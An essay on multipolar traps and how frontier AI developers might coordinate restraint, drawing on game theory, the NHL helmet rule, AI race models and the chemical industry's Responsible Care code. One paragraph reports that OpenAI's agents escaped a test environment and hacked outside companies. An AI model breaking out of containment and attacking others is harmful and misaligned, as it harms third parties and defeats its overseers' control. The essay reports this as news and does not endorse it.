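# Lessons from Multipolar Traps for Coordinating Frontier AI Developers

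## What a multipolar trap is and what it takes to leave one

A multipolar trap is a situation in which many actors, each pursuing its own interest, produce an outcome that all of them like less than one they could reach together. In an arms race, for example, every country pays for weapons, but none ends up safer than if all had spent less. People now apply the idea to frontier developers, the companies building the most capable AI models. A developer may want to delay a release, add safeguards or slow its training, but expect a rival to use the time to pull ahead. If every developer reasons this way, none holds back, even if each would be willing to do so if the others did.

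Restraint here means any of these costly acts of caution. Competitors in other fields have tried to get one another to show restraint through voluntary codes, promises that depend on what rivals do, outside enforcers and law. Some of these efforts changed behaviour, while others had very little effect. The difference depends partly on whether the competitors were trapped by a lasting incentive to cheat or only by a lack of trust.

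### Why nobody leaves alone

*Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014), is the best-known account of multipolar traps. It goes through fourteen cases, including sweatshops, arms races, scientific publishing and the US Congress. In each, participants compete for one thing, such as profit, votes or military strength, and get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest follow or drop out. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but they have lost what they sacrificed. Alexander's garment manufacturer, for example, would like to pay his workers more, but cheaper rivals would then put him out of business, and many of those rivals may feel the same way.

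The name Moloch comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Moloch is a god of the Hebrew Bible to whom people sacrificed children, and Ginsberg makes him stand for everything monstrous in modern civilisation. Alexander reads the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps things the way they are if everybody hates them. He doesn't think a demon is responsible, but he pictures the system as a person to show how little it resembles one, since nobody planned it and there is nobody to plead with.

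These cases are traps because no participant can get out by acting alone. The solution is usually obvious from what Alexander calls a god's-eye view, such as every country halving its army. But a country that does this alone invites invasion, and a scientist who alone adopts stricter statistics gets fewer striking results to publish. Alexander lists four things that have kept the world from the worst outcomes: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three. In his analysis, coordination requires an agreement and a means of enforcing it. Governments have both, but so do guilds, schools and groups of friends, as when students shun a cheat. He warns that the people who staff these institutions also compete for jobs and status, and can end up in traps themselves.

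Alexander treats all fourteen cases as one phenomenon and passes over a difference that matters a good deal for the remedy. In one thought experiment, he imagines a country where every citizen must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who refuses. All of them hate it, yet if they all stopped at once, nobody would have a reason to start again. By contrast, if every country disarmed at once, some would have a reason to rearm, because an army is most useful when nobody else has one.

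### Hockey players and their helmets

The economist Thomas Schelling had described an everyday case of the same problem four decades earlier. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, who suffered a serious head injury from a hockey stick in 1969. Hardly anyone wore a helmet then, and *Newsweek* asked why. Some players were vain, some feared ridicule, and many thought a helmet would slow them down. One player admitted that going without a helmet was foolish: "But I don't—because the other guys don't." He said nobody would mind if the league forced everyone to wear one. Don Awrey, who had seen Green's injury, announced that he would wear a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that Awrey did not.

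Whether a helmet rule must be permanent depends on which explanation applies. A player who thinks a helmet slows him down has an edge without one, even when everyone else wears one, so the rule must stay in force. A player who goes bareheaded because the others do would put a helmet on as soon as they did, so the rule could be lifted once everyone was wearing one.

By the late 1970s, most National Hockey League players wore helmets without being required to, although the popular retelling credits the rule alone. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) said that players left to themselves "invariably" skated without helmets, while voting in secret ballots for a rule to require them. But Hockey Blog In Canada's *Waiving Off Safety* (2020) quotes a joint statement by the league and the players' union that 70 percent of players wore helmets in the 1978–79 season. The league made helmets compulsory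 in August 1979, and only for players who had signed their first professional contract after 1 June of that year. Other players could sign a waiver and continue without a helmet. Few did so for long. Barry (2019), writing in a hockey magazine, found that no more than ten players still skated without helmets ten years later. The last of them, Craig MacTavish, retired in 1997.

According to Barry, the league lifted the helmet rule for two seasons, from 1992 to 1994, but almost no one took advantage. Greg Smyth, a Calgary defenseman, played ten games without a helmet and then put it back on, and in the second season MacTavish was the only bareheaded player in the league. If going bareheaded had given each player an edge regardless of what the others did, more of them would probably have taken their helmets off. For most players, the obstacle to wearing a helmet seems to have been what the other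 players were doing. Habit is another possible explanation, since by 1992 most of the league had never played professionally without a helmet, and two seasons is a short trial.

### Six developers

Suppose, for example, that six AI developers each decide whether to restrain themselves. Each developer that does so loses 5 points but gives all six developers, including itself, 2 points each, perhaps because accidents become rarer and the public trusts the industry more. If all six restrain themselves, each gains 12 points and loses 5, ending with 7. If none does, each ends with 0. A developer that restrains itself alone gains 2 points and loses 5, ending with minus 3. A developer that doesn't restrain itself while the other five do ends with 10.

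The table shows a developer's result for each possible number of restraining rivals. The last two columns cover a variant of the game. In it, a developer that restrains still loses 5, but restraint produces nothing unless all six developers restrain, in which case each receives 12.

| Rivals that restrain | Restrain | Don't restrain | Variant: restrain | Variant: don't restrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
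| 0 | −3 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 0 |

In the original game, not restraining is better by exactly 3 points in every row. A developer that stops restraining saves 5 points and loses only its own 2-point share of the benefit, whatever its rivals do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both kept quiet. Defecting means making the choice that is better for oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) describes a many-player version, the public goods game, in which the gain from defecting is the same however many others cooperate. Universal defection is its only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which no player gains by changing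 its own choice alone. The six developers therefore each finish with 0 points, although each would get 7 if all of them restrained. When one developer defects from full restraint, it gains 3 points and the other five lose 10 in total.

Good intentions at the outset do not change this arithmetic, but a penalty can. Suppose an inspector catches a defecting developer with probability p and fines it F. The fine removes the temptation to defect only if the expected fine, p × F, is at least 3, and at exactly 3 the developer is indifferent. If detection is certain, a fine of 3 is enough. If the inspector catches half of all violations, the fine must be 6, and if it catches only a tenth, the fine must be 30. If the inspector catches half of the defectors but also fines a tenth of the innocent, the required fine rises from 6 to 7.5, because restraint also carries a risk of being fined.

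The figure of 3 isn't fixed either. If a rival's progress raised the loss from restraint from 5 to 8, defection would gain 6, and a fine that had worked the year before would stop working. A fine also works only if somebody will collect it.

The blog Nintil, in a reply to Alexander, objects that he assumes people are entirely selfish, and suggests that assuming they are 95 percent selfish would make his conclusions much less bleak. In the example, that wouldn't be enough. A developer that restrains itself loses 3 points and gives its rivals 10. If it valued their points at 5 percent of its own, it would weigh a loss of 3 against a gain of 0.5. It would have to value them at 30 percent to break even. But caution also benefits people outside the industry. If the same restraint were worth another 50 points to the public, a weight of 5 percent would be just enough. So Nintil's objection has some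 force where the people at risk far outnumber the competitors, provided that whoever makes the decision gives them that weight while answering to investors.

A harder problem is that the six may not agree on what restraint is worth. A developer that thinks the dangers are exaggerated might get only half a point from each act of restraint. When everyone restrains, it gains 3 points and loses 5, which leaves it worse off than in the race. That developer isn't trapped, so the others would have to compel it or pay it to restrain. Hockey had players like this. Barry reports that Harold Snepsts, who played 17 seasons, still thinks compulsory helmets and the visors that followed made the game less safe, because players began to carry their sticks higher.

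### When trust is enough

The variant in the table is a stag hunt. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) takes the name from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, though each can catch a hare alone. Each hunter does best by hunting deer if the others do and hare if they don't, so the game has two equilibria. A hunter who expects the others to hunt deer has no incentive to defect, but he risks catching nothing if they don't.

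In the variant, a developer that restrains itself gives up 5 whatever its rivals do, and gains 12 only if all five of them also restrain themselves. Not restraining is worth 0. If q is the probability that all five rivals restrain themselves, restraint is the better choice when 12q is greater than 5, so q must exceed 5/12, or about 42 percent. If the rivals decide independently and are equally reliable, the developer must think each one is at least about 84 percent likely to restrain itself, since 0.84^5 is roughly 0.42. A developer that gave each rival an even chance would put the probability of full restraint at 1 in 32 and would not restrain itself.

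Enough trust is harder to build as the group grows. With one rival, 42 percent confidence that it will cooperate is enough. With nine rivals, the required confidence in each is 91 percent, and with 99 it is above 99 percent. Skyrms quotes David Hume's observation that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a shared meadow, but a thousand people never could.

The two games need different remedies because certainty that others will show restraint favors restraint in a stag hunt but defection in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each developer knew that its five rivals would show restraint. In the stag hunt, it would get 7 for doing the same and nothing otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would get 7 for restraint but 10 for defecting. A summit, a public promise or a hotline can therefore solve a stag hunt, but it doesn't remove the incentive to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling drew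 a similar distinction between improvements that enforce themselves once people confidently expect them and those that need coercion, an enforceable contract or some way of making each person's choice conditional on everyone else's.

Penalties also help in a stag hunt, but less than one might expect. An expected fine of 3, which removes the temptation in the prisoner's dilemma, only lowers the trust each developer needs in each rival from 84 percent to about 70 percent. To make restraint safe regardless of what the others do, the expected fine would have to cover the whole cost of 5.

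The game people are in can also change. Skyrms shows that a prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt when the same players are likely enough to meet again, because a player who cheats today can lose tomorrow's cooperation. If each of the six developers restrains for as long as all the others have, and stops for good after any defection, a defector gets 10 once and 0 ever after, while a developer that keeps restraining gets 7 a round. Restraint then pays if the chance of a further round is above 30 percent. If rivals need two rounds to notice a defection, the defector gets 10 twice, and the chance has to be above 55 percent. Slow detection can therefore undo an arrangement that would otherwise have held, and a developer that expects the next round to settle the contest has no future cooperation to protect. Repetition also doesn't remove the need for trust, because everyone defecting from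 the start is still an equilibrium of the repeated game.

*Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, a forum post, goes further and suggests that apparent prisoner's dilemmas in ordinary life are usually stag hunts because of repetition, reputation and contracts. That may be true among people who deal with each other every week. Whether it is true of a few companies racing for a large prize depends on what they gain and lose by waiting.

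### What a mechanism can change

Anyone who wants to end a multipolar trap can try to change the payoffs, what the competitors know about each other, or who is competing.

Rewards can change payoffs just as fines can. A subsidy of 3 for restraint affects the choice in the same way as a guaranteed fine of 3 for defecting, though a different party pays. Making restraint less burdensome also works. If shared research cut the burden from 5 points to below 2, each developer would restrain itself out of self-interest. Schelling notes that a rule can also change what an act means. A hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, investors may see an AI company's caution as weakness when the company chooses it, but as ordinary compliance when every company has to do it.

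Information matters in both games, but for different reasons. In a stag hunt, players who see their rivals holding back have reason to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, information helps only if someone acts on it, either an enforcer who becomes more likely to detect cheating or a rival who will stop cooperating in response. Helmets were an easy case because everyone in the arena could see them. Schelling contrasts visible choices with ones that people can hide, such as carrying a loaded gun, and with ones that nobody could prove even if they wanted to, such as not having fouled a public pond. A company's decision to slow its training looks more like the pond example. Verification, which is how one party establishes that another has done what it promised, is therefore a large part of any remedy for AI, whichever game the developers are in.

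Changing who takes part can matter as much as changing the rules. Suppose a seventh developer arrives and never restrains. In the prisoner's dilemma, the original six still get 7 each if they hold together, and the newcomer gets 12 without restraining, so the arrangement can survive. In the stag hunt, if success now requires all seven, the six lose 5 each and the arrangement collapses. The number of developers can also determine whether there is a dilemma at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when players divide a fixed benefit, each share shrinks as the group grows and the incentive to defect rises. If restraint were worth 12 points in total, two developers would get 6 each from an act costing 5, so each would have reason to restrain regardless of what the other did. Among twelve developers, each would get 1 and gain 4 by defecting. However, an agreement can be worth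 joining even if it doesn't include everyone. Three of the original six who restrain together already come out a point ahead, although that doesn't show that such a group would hold together.

Skyrms also found that the outcome depends on who deals with whom. In most of his models, a population hunting hare stays there because anyone who tries for deer alone does worse. But if one central figure deals with everyone and seldom changes strategy, his switch to deer can bring the rest over within two rounds, and his switch back can reverse the change just as fast. In other models, which Skyrms developed with the mathematician Robin Pemantle, players can choose their partners. Deer hunters then learn to seek each other out, and if they do so faster than people change strategies, the hare hunters start to copy them. These are simple models of small groups, but they suggest that a large customer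 or a regulator with whom every developer must deal could have more influence than its size implies.

The NHL's method was to apply the rule only to new players and wait, and it has just done so again. Under the collective agreement that took effect in September 2026, as the NHL describes it, players who debut this season or later must wear cut-resistant neck protection, while those with earlier experience in the league may choose. This avoids a fight with the people who have the most to lose, but it can delay full adoption by as long as a player's career. That delay is tolerable in hockey. In AI, the established companies are the ones building the most capable models, so exempting them would leave most of the problem unsolved.

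### How to tell whether a mechanism worked

A high rate of compliance doesn't show that an agreement has changed anyone's behavior. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that states often keep treaties because they write treaties that require little of them. They were responding to scholars who had concluded that enforcement hardly matters, since states mostly keep their treaties with little of it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that observation but not the conclusion. For them, the important measure is an agreement's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The same can happen with companies. If a precaution lowers a developer's payoff by 1 point and raises it by 2, the developer will take it anyway, so a pledge to take it will always be kept but won't change what the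 developer does.

The test of any code, pledge or law is whether competitors made a sacrifice they would not otherwise have made, and whether it lasted. Nobody can observe what they would otherwise have done, but one can look at conduct before the mechanism began, at competitors outside it, or at what happens when it lapses. The helmet rule does only moderately well by this test. Seven players in ten already wore helmets before it existed, and it exempted the holdouts. Some players also wore helmets voluntarily. MacTavish, whom the rule left free to choose, started his career in one because he was used to it from college, and took it off only later. The rule probably sped up and completed a change that was already under way, and the change lasted, even through the two seasons without a rule.

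Whether good conduct should outlast enforcement depends on the game. In a stag hunt, it should continue after enforcement ends, as it seems to have done in hockey. In a prisoner's dilemma, it should collapse, and the collapse is evidence that enforcement had been working. A promise with no enforcement behind it is not really tested until keeping it puts the party that made it at a disadvantage. For an AI developer, that is likely to happen in the month a rival releases a stronger model, so keeping the promise in the quieter months before is weak evidence of whether the developer will continue to keep it.

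## What an AI developer gains and loses by holding back

In the example of the six developers, each lost 5 points by holding back. A real company would lose sales, unsettle investors and fall behind in the race. OpenAI's autumn of 2026 gives a rough idea of how large the lost sales can be. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company's annualised revenue, a projection of recent sales over a full year, was $50 billion at the end of November. That was about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent less than OpenAI had hoped for, largely because its newest model, GPT-6.2, had a disappointing debut. The company was therefore about $12.5 billion a year short of its target, or roughly $1 billion a month. A brief delay to a good model would probably reduce revenue by less, since some customers would wait for it.

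### The money at stake

Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, grew quickly in the same months. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) puts its third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That is more than the $16.3 billion that Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026) gives for the whole first half of the year. A three-month delay that looked affordable in the spring would have put far more revenue at risk by the autumn.

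On 19 November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. It offered 980 million at $83 each, about $81 billion in all, and ended the day with a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, as ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports. It has also committed to spending nearly $900 billion, and those bills will come due even if it hasn't released the models meant to pay for them.

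Shareholders may not reward caution. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes a scenario in which OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot and analysts fault Anthropic for being overtaken through too much caution, although its own leaders still think they were right to wait. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against its wider mission of developing AI responsibly. That gives its directors some room to choose restraint, but Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors could value the shares less because of it.

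OpenAI has less room to hold back. It spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026), and Landymore puts its latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that the company has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round and has postponed its own share listing to 2027. It now wants employees to concentrate on short-term revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). Google and Meta can draw on their other businesses, but they too are spending heavily on AI. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) puts this year's capital spending at up to $205 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet, and up to $145 billion for Meta.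 Holding back will therefore be hardest for a company that needs investors to fund its next year.

Restraint also brings a developer some benefits. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that customers often pay more for safer products, and that a company that avoids accidents also avoids lawsuits, burdensome regulation and damage to its reputation. They expect these rewards to be weaker in AI than in other industries, because buyers can't easily tell how safe a model is and much of the harm from an accident may fall on people who never bought it. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so a catastrophe far larger than its assets costs it no more than an ordinary bankruptcy.

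Being first may matter less than developers think. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and from how customers and regulators have reacted to it. Askell and colleagues accept that this could outweigh the advantages of leading, and say they are analyzing the more pessimistic case, in which being first is a net advantage.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A lead is worth more if the leading model can help build the next one. Suppose a developer three months ahead of its rival builds a model that doubles the speed of its research. The rival needs three months to build an equally good model, and in that time the leader does what used to be six months' work. The rival will then work at double speed too, so it will still be three months behind, but the gap in capability will have doubled. A developer that pauses for a month will also give up twice as much progress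 as before. Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game that companies play only once, which weakens the incentive to cooperate.

Developers have given conflicting accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its successors. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The laboratory attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

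On 29 November, The News International published *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders. He said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it rests on measurements rather than one executive's judgement.

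A developer's incentives depend on what it believes. If it expects a rival's next model to speed up the rival's research, it has a reason to hurry, even if that expectation is wrong.

### How rivals and information affect safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability, set by chance between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind whose AI works, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.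 Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when μ is small.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same safety level s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's victory. But lowering safety also makes its own victories more dangerous, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams keep lowering safety until the gain and the loss balance, at s = μ/(en), or stay at full safety if that is 1 or more. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. Each team in the larger group is less likely to win, so it loses less by making its victory more dangerous.

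Armstrong and colleagues then let each team learn its own capability, and finally everyone's. When teams know only their own capability, weaker teams cut safety more. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead means large risks. The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give.

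| Teams | μ | e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |

More teams mean more danger in every column here. But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks.

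Total ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but it requires that teams not know even their own abilities. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation. Developers now test their own models extensively, so the last two columns are the relevant ones. Comparing them shows that learning about rivals raises the danger when skill matters and enmity is high, as in the first row, and lowers it in the last two rows, where risk-taking matters more and enmity is lower.

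The harmful effect also depends on what teams learn and what they can do. They see each other's capability but not each other's precautions, they choose only once, and they can't make agreements or punish anyone. A close rival therefore only gives them a reason to take risks. Coming second is also worth no more than coming last, unlike in a market where several developers have customers.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that secrecy between AI companies does harm. In its model, two firms each choose a speed of development and can change it at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If they can see each other's progress, each can deliberately limit its speed (pacing) for as long as the other does. But if firms keep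 new models hidden until release, one that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices.

At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if this hidden period is short enough. With one set of numbers from their paper, and assuming the risk is constant whenever a firm outruns safety, raising that risk from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable hidden period about seven times longer. Knowing a rival's progress is therefore dangerous when a developer can only respond by going faster, but it supports restraint when each developer can make its own conduct depend on the other's.

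### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, use "cooperate" to mean maintaining an acceptable investment in safety. They identify five factors that make a company more willing to do so. One is trust that others will cooperate too. The other four are payoffs: a large gain if everyone cooperates, a small loss if the company cooperates but others don't, a small gain from exploiting others' cooperation, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates.

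Present conditions are poor on at least two of these. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments could lose a great deal by slowing down alone. Askell and colleagues also expect close competition to increase the gain from exploiting a rival's restraint, and the leading developers are close, with open-weight models not far behind. Differences in belief make cooperation harder still, because a company that thinks the risks are small sees little harm in failing to reciprocate, and its more cautious rivals, knowing this, expect less cooperation from it.

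Askell and colleagues suggest correcting mistaken beliefs about the risks and about rivals' interests, doing safety research jointly, opening development to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. They concede that reducing a company's options to cooperating or defecting is too simple. A company may defect without meaning to, because it didn't foresee the effects of underinvesting in safety, and its rivals may not be able to tell whether it has kept an agreement.

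### The belief that one's own company is more careful

Some developers say they build powerful AI because less careful companies would otherwise lead. In Amodei's version of this argument, refusing to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore set out to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, so that others would compete on safety too.

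A developer's concern for safety can lead it to take more risks if it believes its rival is less careful. Suppose two developers are equally likely to win, and each would have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it won. Each believes the other's figure is 30 percent, and so puts the overall danger at 20 percent. One of them can raise its chance of winning to 70 percent by cutting some precautions, but this raises its own risk to 15 percent. It now puts the overall danger at 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 30, or 19.5 percent, and concludes that the cut has made the world slightly safer. If its rival reasons the same way, their chances are even again and the true danger has risen from 10 to 15 percent. Both are worse off even if one of them is right about the other. If the real risks are 10 and 30 percent and each developer adds 5 points, the overall danger rises from 20 to 25 percent.

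The argument is sounder if rivals copy the careful company's precautions. Amodei's own essay suggests that this hasn't been enough, since he now wants companies to coordinate limits on the pace of progress, with government help. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he "is not worried enough to delay going public." That is weaker evidence than Karpf makes it, because a company that thinks safety depends on its staying in front would also want the money from going public. But that belief can justify almost anything that keeps the company in front, unless the company says in advance what would make it stop.

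### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* and the legal paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) both call the race a prisoner's dilemma. More than 1,200 AI company employees have signed a petition saying that no company can risk slowing down alone. But a reluctance to slow down alone fits a stag hunt just as well. Which game it is depends on what a developer would do if it knew that all its rivals were holding back.

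*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state that cares most about survival would prefer joint restraint and would race only if it expected others to. The paper starts from an assumption that advocates of racing make, that the first state to build an AI far beyond human ability would gain a decisive military advantage. Rivals who believed this would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI that could defeat a great power's military would also endanger its makers if they lost control of it, and even if they kept control, it would give a few people extreme power at home. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that racing isn't in the racer's interest.

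Only part of this carries over to companies. A company can profit from a lead far too small to matter militarily, and it has more reason to worry about losing control of its AI than about an enemy attack. Suppose all its rivals are holding back, and its business would be worth V if it did the same. Racing would add L to that value, but also a probability d of a disaster that leaves the company with nothing. Racing has the higher expected value if (1 − d)(V + L) is greater than V, so L/V must exceed d/(1 − d). If d is 10 percent, a lead that adds just over 11 percent to the company's value is enough, but if d is 50 percent, the lead must more than double that value. AI that speeds up AI research could raise both L and d, so it doesn't clearly favour either game.

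In this calculation, d is the danger that the developer's own racing adds. A company can be very afraid of AI in general and still estimate that d is near zero because it trusts its own precautions. It will then race even when its rivals hold back. Assurance that rivals will hold back is therefore enough for developers who fear the same catastrophe only if each thinks it could cause that catastrophe itself.

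If the danger is low enough, there may be no trap. In the game used for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development earns more points in every round, and two unsafe players earn more per round than two safe ones. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points each, multiplied by the chance that their accumulated risk doesn't wipe out their earnings. The safe pair does better only if the chance of losing those earnings is above about 13 percent.

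Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a similar result. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full development speed. If the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms earn more if they both race than if they both pace. Above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by pausing briefly even if its rival never does. Between these two rates, racing and pacing are both equilibria and both firms prefer pacing, as in a stag hunt. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this range runs from 0.5 to 1. If models stay hidden for too long, firms in this range face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both want pacing but can't sustain it.

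The best evidence that distrust keeps developers racing would be developers holding back, without any threat of punishment, once they could verify that their rivals were doing the same. Public support for a slowdown is much weaker evidence, because a company that intends to keep racing also benefits if its rivals slow down. Willingness to be inspected is more telling, because a developer in a stag hunt wants its rivals to see its restraint, while one that plans to defect wants secrecy. Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic is therefore some evidence, provided that rivals can learn what the evaluators find.

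A vivid enough danger can outweigh competition for a while and lead a developer to pause alone. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, Axios reports. However, pausing after a public embarrassment may also help a developer's business.

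Anthropic's stock market listing has created another test of how investors view restraint. If the main developers ever agree to wait and one resumes early, the change in that developer's share price will show whether investors value the lead more than they fear the consequences.

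## Voluntary codes in other industries

A voluntary code is a set of standards that companies promise to follow although no law requires them to. Most codes carry no fines, so a company in a prisoner's dilemma has an incentive to sign, take the credit and carry on as before. In most industries, it is hard to check whether companies do this. But American chemical plants have had to report their toxic emissions every year since 1987, and only some belonged to companies that had signed a code. Economists have used those reports to test two programmes, one run by the industry and one by the government.

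### How a code can work, and how it can fail

Companies in the same industry share a reputation. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) describe polls in which most people did not distinguish individual chemical companies from the industry as a whole, so one company's accident hurt them all. That gives the largest and best-known companies a reason to raise everyone's standards, even if some rivals free-ride, sharing the benefit but not the cost. Jennifer Nash observes in a National Academies volume that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust.

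Fear of new laws can have a similar effect. A new law usually applies to the whole industry, so some companies may cut pollution to prevent one even if others do nothing. Similarly, three of the six developers in the earlier example came out a point ahead by showing restraint together. A code can also spread better methods through workshops, and chief executives who must compare their results with their rivals' may be embarrassed into improving them.

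However, a company can often get credit for joining a code without following it. In the example, restraint left a developer 3 points worse off. Suppose that membership in a code brings 4 points of goodwill from customers and regulators. A member that follows the code ends 1 point ahead, while one that ignores it ends 4 points ahead if it isn't exposed. If outsiders expose each violator with probability p, and an exposed violator loses all 4 points, following the code is the better choice only if 4(1 − p) is less than 1, which means that outsiders must expose more than three in four violators.

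Careless companies may also be the most eager to join, a problem known as adverse selection. A shared label makes them harder to distinguish from careful companies, and after an accident they can cite their membership as evidence of good intentions. Careful companies then get less credit than they deserve and may leave. Vague duties make the problem worse because outsiders can't easily show that anyone has broken them.

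### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of people who viewed the American chemical industry favourably was already falling, and it dropped from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989, the industry's main trade body, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code named Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

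The code contained ten principles and more than a hundred management practices, but it set no targets for results. Its section on pollution called for continuing reductions in waste without saying how large they should be. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel persistent offenders but had not expelled anyone.

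King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Companies in the programme polluted more than expected at the start and improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could report large cuts that had nothing to do with the programme. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

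The study is better evidence that the code didn't help than that it did harm. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the gap in improvement between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members did. The fact that members started out dirtier doesn't show that the code attracted polluters, because the association was more than a century old and imposed the code on its existing members, and companies that joined later were much like them.

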